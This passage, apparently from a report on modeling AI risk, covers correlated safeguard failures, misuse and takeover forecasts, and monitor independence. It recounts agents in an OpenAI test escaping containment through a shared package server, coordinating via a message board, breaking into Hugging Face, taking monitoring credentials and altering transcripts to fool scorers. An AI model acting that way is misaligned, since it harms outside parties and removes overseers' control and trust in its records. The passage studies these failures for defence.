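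Bands can also hide the effect of a modest safeguard. If each band covers a factor of ten and estimates are spread evenly across each band on a logarithmic scale, a safeguard that halves the risk moves the estimate into a lower band only about 30 percent of the time. Bands reflect how little anyone knows about the risk, but they don't help much in choosing between two moderately good safeguards.

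### Defenses hidden in the attack rate

Murray and colleagues at the research organization SaferAI calculate the yearly damage from one kind of attack by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. They first estimate these quantities for attackers without useful AI, as a baseline. Then they ask experts how each quantity would change if the attackers had an AI that could solve particular test problems.

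*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. It divides each attack into steps using ATT&CK, a public catalog of 14 aims that attackers pursue, such as getting into a network or stealing passwords.

The baseline already accounts for most of the target's existing defenses. One model describes a criminal group that attacks a small company with ransomware, which locks the victim's files until the victim pays. In the method paper, Murray and colleagues estimate a 50 percent chance that the group can run its own programs on the company's computers, with a plausible range of 20 to 90 percent. They had already considered antivirus software and tools that watch for suspicious behavior when they made this estimate. An analyst who later cut it to 25 percent, on the grounds that antivirus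 software stops half of these attempts, would be counting that software twice.

Murray and colleagues do not account for the AI developer's own safeguards in the cyber models. They assume that attackers have full use of the AI's dangerous abilities because the attackers have either bypassed its safeguards or modified an open-weight model, which anyone can download. This is realistic for open-weight models, but it may leave out an effective safeguard when people can reach the AI only through the developer's own service.

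A safeguard that keeps attackers from using an AI reduces only the damage the AI adds, because they can still attack without it. Suppose a type of attack causes $100 million in damage a year without AI and $150 million with it. If a safeguard keeps the AI from 90 percent of otherwise similar attackers, it prevents 90 percent of the extra $50 million, and the total falls to $105 million. An analyst who divided the whole $150 million by ten would get $15 million, far less than the damage attackers caused before they had AI.

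The cyber models also leave out new defenses that companies might adopt in response, on the grounds that attackers will probably take up AI faster than defenders. This assumption is reasonable for a short forecast, but it makes the estimate less useful as the forecast period grows.

Under SaferAI's method, analysts should avoid adding a step if an earlier one already covers the same way of failing, because that would count the failure twice. For example, ATT&CK lists evading defenses as a separate aim, but an attacker has to evade them while doing nearly everything else. Murray and colleagues therefore sometimes drop that step or set its probability to 100 percent. They sometimes do the same with preparation, because an attacker who fails to prepare never launches the attack, and the number of attempts in the model already reflects this.

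### Skilled attackers and conditional steps

In the cyber models, the chance that a step in an attack succeeds depends on the steps before it. Murray and colleagues ask experts for the chance that each step succeeds, given that the previous one has. They argue that this is equivalent to conditioning on all the earlier steps, because an attack needs every step to succeed.

It is equivalent only if the expert takes "the previous step succeeded" to mean that the whole attack has succeeded so far. Suppose half of the attackers are skilled and succeed at any step with probability 0.9, while the other half succeed with probability 0.1. Each step then has an average probability of 0.5. For an attack with ten steps, the possible estimates are:

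| How the analyst treats the steps | Probability that the attack succeeds |
|---|---|
| All ten are independent | 0.001 |
| Each depends only on the step before it | 0.08 |
| Each depends on all the earlier steps | 0.17 |

The attackers who get through the first few steps are nearly all skilled, so the later steps are much easier for them than for the average attacker. Assuming the steps are independent makes the estimate about 180 times too low.

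For alternative routes, assuming independence overstates the risk instead. If the same attackers have two ways into a network and need only one, assuming independence gives a 0.75 chance of getting in, but the true figure is 0.59, because an unskilled attacker who fails at one route will probably fail at the other. SaferAI's formula for combining separate routes assumes independence. It also leaves out the link between the number of attackers and their chance of success, although Murray and colleagues expect more people to attack when success becomes more likely.

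The numbers that go into these models are weak too. Nine human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one of the nine kinds of attack. For the others, Murray and colleagues prompted a language model to play five different security specialists, and one human expert checked the answers. For the attack that both groups assessed, the human experts' estimate of the added risk was up to ten or more times the simulated experts' estimate. Murray and colleagues therefore advise against using the exact figures for decisions.

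Murray and colleagues ran a small test of the baselines. They falsified three of the twelve probabilities in one model and warned a reviewer that some might be false. He objected to all three. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one reviewer who knew to look for false values.

### Testing several safeguards together

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) explicitly lists the safeguards of a hypothetical developer whose AI assistant could help a novice cause large-scale harm. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

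The developer trains the assistant to refuse dangerous requests and uses filters to block any that get through. It also checks users' identities, bans suspicious accounts, pays people who report jailbreaks (tricks for getting past the safeguards), and regularly updates the assistant and filters to resist these tricks.

The developer pays a red team, a group of people who try to defeat the safeguards, and measures how long the team takes to get harmful requests answered. It uses this time instead of a failure probability for each safeguard. If one trick gets past both the assistant and the filters, the team finishes sooner, so the measurement reflects this shared weakness without any assumption about whether the safeguards fail independently.

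Only account bans get a separate test. The main team keeps its accounts, but the developer adds time to the team's total whenever it would have banned one. A second team finds out how much time to add by trying to get around the identity checks.

The developer then works out how many people would give up. If a person makes $Q$ requests a day, then $r$ requests take $r/Q$ days without safeguards. Let $E(r)$ be the extra days needed to get around the safeguards. The same progress now takes longer, so the chance of causing the harm after a given time becomes

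$$p_{\text{with}}\left(\frac{r}{Q} + E(r)\right) = p_{\text{without}}\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right).$$

The expected damage per year is

$$aD\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f(t)\,dt,$$

where $a$ is the number of attempts a year, $D$ is the expected damage from a success, and $f(t)$ describes how much time people are willing to spend.

A simplified example shows how the delay becomes credit. Suppose ten people a year make an attempt, and anyone who spends enough time succeeds with probability 0.2. These numbers are also illustrative:

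| Situation | Time needed | People willing to spend it | Successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI assistant | 40 weeks | 5 percent | 0.1 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 10 weeks | 50 percent | 1.0 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 20 weeks | 15 percent | 0.3 |

The assistant adds 0.9 successes a year without safeguards and 0.2 with them. The safeguards work by making the project take too long for most people, so they don't need to be unbeatable.

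The other terms already include the effect of defenses outside the company. Clymer and colleagues explain that measures that make society more resilient would lower either the damage from a successful attempt or the chance that an attempt succeeds. If experts base that chance on past attempts, some of which the police stopped, an analyst can't then multiply by a separate factor for the police, because that would count their effect twice.

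The model assumes that attempts are independent. That fails if somebody publishes a jailbreak that works on every request, because all later attempts become easier. When Clymer and colleagues simulate this with their example settings, the risk takes three months to cross the developer's limit, and the developer promises to fix the problem or restrict access within one month. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that this response may be too slow for a harm that somebody could cause within days.

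### A software agent with three safeguards

Few models measure safeguards together in this way. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop with 22 experts, concludes that "most current models simply assume parameter independence", usually without good reason. An AI that is good at writing malicious software, for example, is probably also good at hiding it. But ten parameters form 45 pairs that might be related, and estimating each relationship adds another uncertain number.

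An example with only a few safeguards shows the effect such assumptions can have. A company uses an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by running commands and operating other software. Sometimes the agent tries to do something outside its assigned job, such as opening another company's database. The numbers below are illustrative.

The agent makes 100 out-of-scope attempts a year, spread evenly across its deployments. Network isolation should stop it from reaching outside systems, but fails with probability 0.01. A monitoring program checks the agent's actions and misses an out-of-scope attempt with probability 0.1. A human reviewer looks at the cases the monitor flags and wrongly approves an out-of-scope attempt with probability 0.2.

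Multiplying everything gives 100 × 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.02 harmful events a year. That's one in 50 years.

The reviewer never sees what the monitor misses, so this calculation is wrong to treat the reviewer as a backup. The two form a chain, like the alarm and operator at the fuel depots, and the pair fails if either one does. The probability that the pair fails is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28, which gives 0.28 harmful events a year.

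Now suppose an audit finds that 5 percent of deployments have no network isolation, because somebody turned it off or never set it up. Then the average probability that isolation fails is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0595, and the total rises to about 1.67 harmful events a year.

The model also leaves out a safeguard, the outside systems' own login checks, which the company doesn't control. If these independently stop 90 percent of the attempts that reach them, the total falls to about 0.17.

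| Calculation | Isolation fails | Monitor and reviewer fail | Outside checks fail | Harmful events per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply all three safeguards | 0.01 | 0.02 | Left out | 0.02 |
| Treat monitor and reviewer as a chain | 0.01 | 0.28 | Left out | 0.28 |
| Include deployments without isolation | 0.0595 | 0.28 | Left out | 1.67 |
| Credit the outside checks | 0.0595 | 0.28 | 0.1 | 0.17 |

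The second estimate is within a factor of two of the last one because its two errors partly cancel. Ignoring the missing isolation makes it about six times too low, and ignoring the outside checks makes it ten times too high.

The corrections also change what the company should fix. In the first calculation, halving either the monitor's misses or the reviewer's errors would halve the harm. With the chain in place, halving the reviewer's errors would reduce the harm by 32 percent. Halving the monitor's misses would reduce it by 14 percent, because the reviewer would wrongly approve a fifth of the extra cases the monitor caught. Setting up isolation in the remaining 5 percent of deployments would reduce the harm by 83 percent.

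The company also has to know how it counted the 100 attempts. If it counted the monitor's flags, it missed 10 percent of attempts, and the real number is about 111. If it counted only attempts that reached an outside system, the count already excludes those the isolation stopped, so multiplying by 0.0595 again would make the estimate about 17 times too low.

### High failure probabilities and success terms

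The calculation for the monitor and reviewer includes the 0.9 probability that the monitor worked. Rounding that 0.9 to one gives a combined failure probability of 0.1 + 0.2, or 0.30, instead of 0.28. The error is small because the monitor misses only 10 percent of attempts. If the monitor missed 60 percent of attempts and the reviewer wrongly approved 60 percent of flagged cases, the shortcut would give 1.2, which is impossible for a probability. The correct figure is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.6, or 0.84.

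In attack models, this problem can arise without an event as rare as a strong earthquake. The ransomware group had a 50 percent chance of running its own programs, and Murray and colleagues put its chance of gaining administrator control at 70 percent and of collecting the company's data at 90 percent. An analyst who combines alternative routes with probabilities like these has to include the chance that the earlier routes failed. Otherwise, two routes with a 70 percent chance each would add up to a 140 percent chance of success.

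### Carlsmith's six steps

Forecasters use the same arithmetic for events that could happen only once. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated the chance that AI systems would permanently take power from humanity by 2070. He split the forecast into six steps and gave each a probability on the condition that all the earlier ones had happened:

| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps |
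|---|---|
| People become able to build AI systems that can plan and act strategically | 0.65 |
| They have strong incentives to build and use them | 0.80 |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than attractive versions that seek power | 0.40 |
| Some of the systems in use seek power and do great damage | 0.65 |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has lost power | 0.40 |
| The result is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 |

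The product is about 0.05. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent.

The 0.40 for the fifth step implicitly accounts for many safeguards, such as people noticing the damage and correcting the problem. Multiplying the final 5 percent by another factor for emergency regulation would probably count some of that correction twice.

Nate Soares, who then led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, thought 5 percent was much too low. He disagreed with several of the individual probabilities, but he also objected to presenting the problem as a list of steps, because this makes a catastrophe seem to require a series of unlucky events. He argued in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022) that there are many possible routes to catastrophe and that humanity needs many things to go right to avoid it.

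Breaking a forecast into a list of steps can lower the estimated overall probability, because forecasters may be reluctant to give any step a very high probability, even after assuming that all the earlier ones have happened. If six steps each deserve 0.95, the overall probability is 0.74, but a cautious forecaster who gives each step 0.8 will get 0.26.

The list may also leave out other routes to the same outcome. Adding them requires care because they usually share some steps. Suppose there are ten routes like Carlsmith's, all of which need his first two steps but are otherwise independent. Those two steps have a combined probability of 0.52. If both occur, each route leads to the outcome with probability 0.099, so at least one does with probability 0.65. Multiplying by 0.52 gives 0.34. Treating the ten routes as independent would give 0.41, and with enough routes that estimate would approach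 1, even though the true total could never exceed 0.52.

This objection doesn't prove Carlsmith's number wrong, because his probabilities were already conditional. A critic has to show that a particular probability is too low or that a particular route is missing. Listing what must go right for survival can also distort the answer. If survival needs six things to go right and a cautious forecaster gives each a probability of 0.8, catastrophe comes out at 74 percent. A forecaster could estimate the same event both ways and check whether the chances of catastrophe and survival add up to 100 percent. If they don't, at least one list is missing something or has the wrong probabilities.

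### Do trees suit AI at all?

Nuclear analysts can split a reactor into parts, such as pumps and valves, with known failure rates. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that nobody can do this with a modern AI model, because its behavior doesn't come from separate parts with separate jobs. They also object that an AI system may fail in ways the risk tree never included. Unlike a pump, an AI system might also look for ways around its safeguards.

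The software agent's isolation fails with probability 0.01 on a single attempt. If the agent tries five different ways out, and each is independently open with that same probability, isolation fails with probability 0.049. This raises the total, including deployments with no isolation, from 1.67 to about 2.7 harmful events a year before crediting the outside checks. With 100 tries, even a properly isolated agent would get out 63 percent of the time. An analyst can therefore safely use a fixed failure probability only if they know how persistently the agent will search for a way out.

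Jackson and colleagues add that the possible failures of a general-purpose AI are hard to list, and that most models describe one moment while attackers and defenders keep adapting. SaferAI's models include no allowance for unlisted routes. Murray and colleagues set this allowance, called a leak term, to zero for simplicity, so the estimate is too low if an unlisted route exists.

Many safeguards around an AI are much easier to analyze than the AI itself. A company can check whether network isolation is on, count how many planted test cases a monitor misses, and measure how often a reviewer approves something dangerous. A risk tree is a clear way to combine those results.

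The main alternative is a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. Each event's probabilities depend on the events with arrows pointing to it. SaferAI uses these networks with small fault trees and event trees inside them.

Such a network could include a cause that affects both the agent's monitor and the outside checks. Suppose 10 percent of the agent's attempts are disguised as normal work. The monitor misses 55 percent of disguised attempts and 5 percent of the rest, so it still misses 10 percent overall. The outside checks fail at the same rates. Of the attempts the monitor misses, 55 percent are disguised, so the chance that the outside checks also fail rises from 10 to 32.5 percent. If disguises don't affect the reviewer, the total is about 0.27 harmful events a year instead of 0.17.

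An event tree with a fork for disguised attempts would give the same result. A network is more convenient when several causes overlap, and analysts can update it with new evidence. It can also include doubts about the evidence. For example, Murray and colleagues warn that tests may understate what an AI can do, perhaps because it deliberately performs badly. That would lower the estimates in every model that relies on those tests, so it is a common cause, like a badly calibrated sensor.

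In a Bayesian network, an event with ten yes-or-no causes needs 1,024 probabilities, one for each combination of causes, and experts can't estimate that many reliably. Analysts can reduce the number by assuming that each cause acts independently, but that is the assumption they wanted to avoid. A standard network also can't contain a loop, such as an attack that leads to a better defense, which then leads to a different attack. Jackson and colleagues report that workshop participants doubted whether more detailed models were worth building with so little data, since the detail could give a false sense of accuracy.

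Jackson and colleagues suggest using several models and checking whether they favor the same safeguards, even if their totals differ. Here is that check for the software agent:

| Improvement | Reduction in harm, outside checks independent | Reduction in harm, some attempts disguised |
|---|---|---|
| Set up isolation in every deployment | 83 percent | 83 percent |
| Halve the reviewer's errors | 32 percent | 15 percent |
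| Halve the monitor's misses | 14 percent | 28 percent |

Isolation ranks first in both models, so the company can start there without knowing how many attempts are disguised. It needs to know that before choosing between a better monitor and a better reviewer, because their order is reversed between the two models.

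## Evidence on whether AI safeguards hold and fail separately

The failure probabilities in the software agent example were illustrative. To estimate real ones, an analyst has to find out whether each safeguard was in place, how often it fails, and whether it tends to fail along with the others. Some of the most detailed evidence comes from July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

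### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether an AI model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI intended the agents to work without direct internet access or contact with one another, but they could install software from a package server inside its research network. Some of them used that server to reach the internet, and between July 11 and 13 they broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems.

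According to OpenAI's August technical report, the company switched off the filters that block dangerous cyber requests to measure the models' full abilities. The agents also lacked two protections that OpenAI uses in its products: a system prompt, which gives an agent standing instructions, and an automatic reviewer that checks risky actions. A risk tree for these tests should give no credit to any of these three safeguards, however well they work for customers.

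| Safeguard | State during the tests | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber filters, product system prompt, automatic reviewer | Off or absent | They could not act |
| Block on direct internet access | On | It stopped at least one attempt, but the package store offered a way around it |
| Separation between agents | Incomplete, because they shared the package store | About 1,200 agents exchanged messages |
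| Security alerts | Working | They went off on June 27 and July 5, before the break-in |
| Staff who could stop the tests | On call | They let the tests continue in June, and testing resumed on July 7 after a repair |
| Hugging Face's response | Outside OpenAI's control | Hugging Face cut the agents off on July 13 |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a series of warning signs that OpenAI missed and failed to act on. Agents began leaving notes for one another on the package store in May, and by May 26 some had reached the internet through it. An internal team noticed both around that time. On June 27, a security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to ExploitGym, but on-call staff advised that they didn't need to stop the test. After an outage on July 4, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of the package store.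 They rebuilt it with tighter settings, but agents reached the internet again less than two days later.

Security monitoring depended on both the alerts and the staff who responded to them, just as a fuel depot depends on both its alarm and its operator. In June, the alerts worked but the response failed, even though the staff had two weeks before the break-in. An analyst who based the credit for monitoring on its detection rate would have left out the staff response.

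OpenAI's own safeguards didn't end the attack either. Two employees of METR, a research group that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behavior. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) uses the agents' transcripts to confirm that the agents lost access on July 13, when Hugging Face says it cut them off. Many of the agents' runs had already ended on July 12, for reasons METR couldn't establish. OpenAI didn't connect its agents to the break-in until July 20.

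### One server behind several barriers

Isolation from the internet and isolation between agents both depended on the package store, though they would look like two separate barriers on a diagram. Agents used the store to reach the internet and to leave messages for each other. Rebuilding it fixed some flaws, but both barriers still depended on it, and the agents soon found another flaw.

The same server also undermined the cleanup. On July 19, agents running a different model used key material that earlier agents had left there to regain administrator control. That day, agents also obtained credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. The tool had already raised the alert that led OpenAI to stop the tests, but the outcome might have been different if the timing had shifted by a few hours. A fault tree would need to include the package store under internet isolation, separation between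 agents, and recovery, and link it to monitoring.

The agents shared what they found, so their attacks weren't independent. METR found that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. One agent found working Hugging Face logins and posted them for the rest. Later it found a first way in, and hundreds of others followed after another agent posted a working copy of the method.

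To illustrate the message board's effect, suppose each of 700 agents has a one in 1,000 chance of finding a way in by itself. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 50 percent, and on average 0.7 agents get in. If the first success lets everyone in, the chance of a break-in is still about 50 percent, but the average number of agents inside rises to about 350. Separation between agents therefore does little to prevent the first break-in but greatly limits how many agents get in afterward.

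The models' training was also supposed to be a safeguard. METR examined 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began. More than 90 percent joined in, though the agents recognized that the attack was outside their task. An analyst who estimated how likely one agent was to hold back, then multiplied across the group as if the agents acted independently, would have missed this.

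Agents in other organizations' tests also caused incidents in 2026. According to a personal blog post, *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, OpenAI said that incidents involving the UK's AI Security Institute and the testing firm Irregular were separate from its own. Separate incidents can still have the same cause, but an analyst needs to identify a vendor, piece of software or faulty setting that they shared before modelling them as a common-cause failure. Otherwise, each incident counts as a separate containment failure in the estimate of how often containment fails.

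### Failure rates that belong to one setup

After the incident, OpenAI measured how often its agents tried to compromise outside infrastructure during ExploitGym. In preliminary tests, giving the agents the system prompt and surrounding software from OpenAI's products cut the rate more than 100-fold.

That factor applies only where the agent has those protections. If 1 percent of a company's runs lacked them, those runs would account for about half of the remaining attempts, much like the deployments without isolation in the software agent example.

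OpenAI also ran its automatic reviewer on records of the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. This result should not be multiplied by the hundredfold reduction, because the recorded actions came from agents without the product prompt. The few dangerous actions that agents still take with the prompt may be the ones the reviewer is most likely to miss. Testing the prompt and the reviewer together would show their combined effect.

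The rate also depends on the tasks. No model had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some of those were probably impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. A rate from ExploitGym would be too high for a test whose tasks all have solutions. OpenAI could also reduce the demand on its containment by removing the impossible tasks.

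In a separate post on long-running agents, OpenAI describes a monitor that can pause a session and let the user decide whether to continue. When OpenAI replayed a small set of internal sessions in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. A replay is a good check that a fix works on known problems, but it can't show how the monitor handles new ones. Even if the monitor had caught all of 20 serious cases, its true miss rate could be as high as 14 percent. After the monitor pauses a session, the user can also tell the agent to continue when it shouldn't.

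OpenAI makes the stronger claim that its expanded monitoring of chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out as it works) would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but the June alert came two weeks before the break-in, and the test continued.

The company has since told staff to pause an activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm. The rule addresses the link that failed in June, but only drills could show whether staff would follow it.

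#### Can the monitor trust the record?

A monitor also needs an accurate record of what the agent did. METR found clear evidence in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, or 7 percent, that agents had altered what the record showed. All the alterations it saw were small tests. They were meant to fool the scoring program, and METR saw no sign of attempts to fool people.

OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. METR, which had not seen OpenAI's report when it published its findings, found altered outputs in the transcripts OpenAI gave it and thought a scoring program would have used records like these. Both accounts can be right only if OpenAI's monitors read a different log from the one METR received. Whether they do greatly affects how much credit a risk model should give the monitor, because an agent that has broken out of containment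 is the one most able to change the record. If it can change the log the monitor reads, the monitor is most likely to fail on the branch where containment has already failed, which is where it is most needed.

METR used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to search the transcripts. The search missed some alterations the investigators knew about, so they think 96 is too low.

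#### When a new model arrives

A safeguard's failure rate can become outdated even if the safeguard doesn't change. OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the model that led the attack and found that attempts to probe forbidden infrastructure became more common as training went on, and that agents' serious unauthorized communication rose sharply. Isolation that held against an early version of the model would have faced many more attempts from a later one.

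OpenAI found that the models wrote very openly in their reasoning about trying to deceive the scorer, which is a reason, for now, to give some credit to a monitor that reads those models' reasoning. If the next model writes less openly, the same monitor will catch less, so the company has to test it again before carrying the credit over. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) likewise says developers must measure independence again whenever they update a model.

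### Seven alignment techniques and their shared weaknesses

Developers also hope to make models safe through training and so rely less on containment and monitoring. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, asked whether seven techniques for doing this would fail under the same conditions. They judged from the literature which of seven possible failure modes applied to each technique.

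The failure modes are:

- the technique costs too much for developers to adopt
- AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly
- models learn early to pretend to be safe
- several AI systems collude
- training on a narrow bad task makes a model misbehave widely
- checking work is not much easier than doing it
- good behavior in training carries over badly to new situations

| Technique | How it works | Failure modes that apply | Unclear |
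|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate the model's answers, and training favors the better ones | 5 | 0 |
| AI feedback | Another AI does some or all of the rating | 6 | 0 |
| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | 6 | 0 |
| Debate | Two AIs argue before a human judge | 5 | 1 |
| Representation engineering | Researchers adjust the model's internal activity | 2 | 0 |
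| Scientist AI | The system explains and predicts but pursues no goals | 1 | 2 |
| Iterated amplification | People split hard tasks into parts for weaker AIs, whose combined work trains a stronger one | 2 | 0 |

The first three share five failure modes. They are cheap and fit the way companies already train models, so a developer could use all three and still have little protection against a shared failure, such as a model that pretends to be safe. Debate and representation engineering overlap much less. According to the table, the only failure mode that clearly affects both is that good behavior doesn't carry over to new situations, and this affects every technique except Scientist AI.

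Dung and Mai give two extreme cases. If ten techniques each fail with probability 0.1, they all fail together one time in ten billion if they are independent, and one time in ten if their failures always coincide. A single shared condition can bring the chance of joint failure close to the second case. Suppose the condition holds with probability 0.1, and each technique independently fails with probability 0.9 when it holds and 0.01 when it doesn't. Each technique still fails about one time in ten overall, but all ten fail together about one time in 29.

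They conclude that researchers should often choose a technique that fails in different cases from their existing ones over a technique that fails less often. For example, suppose a developer's current technique fails with probability 0.1. If the developer adds a second technique that fails with probability 0.05, but only when the first one does, both fail with probability 0.05. If the developer instead adds an independent technique that fails with probability 0.3, both fail with probability 0.03, even though the added technique fails six times as often as the alternative.

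The analysis is theoretical, and Dung and Mai call it exploratory. It contains no probabilities, so two techniques that share five failure modes don't necessarily fail together five times as often as two that share one. Some of the table's entries are also doubtful. According to the table, iterated amplification avoids both deception and collusion, but Dung and Mai write in the text that systems trained this way may be prone to them.

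The first failure mode, high cost, doesn't really belong with the others. Developers won't use a technique that is too expensive, so it will be missing from the branch, and an analyst should count that under whether the safeguard is in place. Scientist AI and iterated amplification look best in the table partly because high cost is only one entry out of seven, but it could rule them out on its own.

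Dung and Mai left monitoring out of their comparison. Researchers have since measured it more directly.

### Several models checking the same work

A company can ask several models to check an agent's work and act on the majority view. The benefit depends on how often they make the same mistakes. If $n$ models have an average error correlation of $\rho$, their votes carry about as much independent evidence as

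$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

separate votes. A correlation of 0 gives $n$ votes, and a correlation of 1 gives a single vote.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine language models as judges, which grade answers. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 questions, whereas fewer than one such case would be expected if their errors were independent.

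*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a lower correlation of 0.206 among ten judges, which made them worth only 3.51 independent judges. Using models from different families, rewording the prompt or changing the random seed in training didn't eliminate the shared errors.

These judges compared or graded text, and none monitored an agent with network access. The effective number of votes also doesn't measure how often all the monitors fail together. For example, if three monitors each miss 10 percent of attacks, and each pair misses the same attack 4 percent of the time, their effective number of votes is 1.8. That number is the same whether all three miss the same attack 4 percent of the time or never. If one alarm is enough to stop the agent, this difference determines how much credit the group should get.

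#### Hard cases

Monitors can fail together even if their developers had no contact and used different methods, because some attacks are harder for everyone to spot. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) credits this argument to Eckhardt and Lee, who made it about programs written by separate teams. Let $\theta$ be the chance that a monitor misses a particular case. If two monitors find the same cases hard but otherwise fail independently, then

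$$P(\text{both miss}) = E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \operatorname{Var}(\theta),$$

where $E$ is the average over all cases. The first term on the right is the usual product of the two miss rates. The second is the variance, which measures how much the difficulty varies from case to case. It can't be negative, so in this model the usual product is never too high.

The disguised attempts in the software agent example made the monitor and the outside checks fail together about three times as often as the usual product of their failure rates would imply.

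Difficulty also seems to explain much of the overlap between real safeguards. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) measured seven defenses against jailbreaks. Two runs of the same attack on an unprotected model succeeded on much the same harmful requests, with a correlation of 0.62. No pair of defenses had a correlation clearly above that. The difficulty of the request accounted for 71 or 83 percent of the association between defenses, depending on the statistical method.

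A developer who replaces one defense with a very different design may therefore gain less than expected, because the requests that most easily got past the old defense could also be the ones that most easily get past the new one. The paper also found that a defense's measured strength depends on the attacker, the model it protects and the other defenses around it. It concludes that a set of defenses "has no measured robustness" if the developer tested each one alone. But in combined tests on a better-protected model, attacks succeeded so rarely that the correlation was hard to estimate, a problem nuclear analysts also have with common-cause failures.

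#### Different evidence for each monitor

Zanolini (2026), in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, studied 12 small models that approve or block payments. For each of three sources of evidence, such as an invoice or a company's own record of the supplier, he used one model from each of four families.

Every attack that reliably got a model to approve a fraud worked through one source and affected only the models that read that source. Four models from different families could all approve a payment if they read the same forged invoice. An analyst should count them as one safeguard because they rely on the same source, just as the depot operators and the alarm relied on one gauge.

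Zanolini therefore tried a rule that approves a payment only if models reading at least two different sources agree. It was as safe as the best rule based on counting votes, but blocked only 0.9 percent of correct payments, compared with 7.4 percent. A vote count must require at least five approvals, because one forged source could produce four. The two-source rule can accept as few as two, so it blocks fewer correct payments when some models wrongly object.

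In the same study, the 12 models failed a worst-case test that Zanolini had set before collecting the data. In one attack on a correct payment, so many models wrongly objected that the remaining approvals all came from one source. No rule could have accepted that payment and still refused every fraud. Adding a simple program that compares the payment's details with the records solved the problem for the attacks he measured.

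Four larger models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, showed the same pattern with frauds, though he hadn't registered those tests in advance. But when the evidence for a correct payment showed an apparent trace of tampering, Opus refused the payment 30 percent of the time and the other three never did. A company that swapped one of these models for another would need to measure its rate of false alarms again.

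This approach suits payments because separate records of them exist. A monitor watching an agent explore a computer network may have only the agent's own activity log, in which case a second monitor would have to read the same log. A network log that the agent can't access could provide another source, and adding one would probably help more than having a third or fourth model read the agent's log.

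Better models may not fail more independently, since *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites work by Goel and colleagues, who found that models' errors become more alike as their abilities improve. It also cites an experiment in which a majority vote among three AI-written programs cut failures from about 387 to 131, a factor of three. Diversity can therefore still be worthwhile, as long as nobody claims the much larger reduction that independent failures would give.

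### Is independence shown or assumed?

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes work to strengthen monitoring, alignment and containment at every stage of training. The company's technical report on the break-in calls for "multiple, overlapping, and independent" security controls, so that agents would have to get past all of them at once.

Some of OpenAI's changes should make failures more independent. High-risk code must now run inside a virtual machine, with one layer of network isolation around the machine and another around the whole cluster. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing shared services like the package store. These are reasonable responses to what went wrong in July, but they show only that OpenAI designed the layers to be separate. The two network layers could still fail together, for example if the same wrong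 entry were copied into both lists of permitted destinations.

The links between training, monitoring and containment are harder to remove. OpenAI had trained persistence into the model that led the attack. Its agents rarely gave up and became more likely to probe their surroundings the longer they worked. Their persistence made them less likely to stop at a boundary and more likely to find a hole in it.

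Training can also change which bad actions the monitor has to catch. Suppose a model takes 80 obvious bad actions and 20 hidden ones, and the monitor misses 5 percent of the obvious ones and half of the hidden ones, or 14 of the 100. Better training then prevents 75 of the obvious actions and none of the hidden ones. An analyst who applied the old 14 percent miss rate to the remaining 25 would expect 3.5 missed actions, but the monitor would miss about 10. Dung and Mai raise a more serious version of this worry about representation engineering, which they think might teach a model to deceive more effectively.

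A developer would normally present such evidence in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties a safety case to the context in which the developer deploys the system. An argument that relied on OpenAI's product filters and system prompt would therefore not have covered the July tests.

To show that monitoring still works after containment fails, a developer could open a gap in the containment of a sealed copy of the system, plant a test attack and see whether the monitor and staff stop it. About 300 independent tests without a miss would show with 95 percent confidence that the monitor and staff together fail less than 1 percent of the time. Showing a failure rate below one in 10,000 with the same confidence would take about 30,000 tests, and a new model could make the results out of date.
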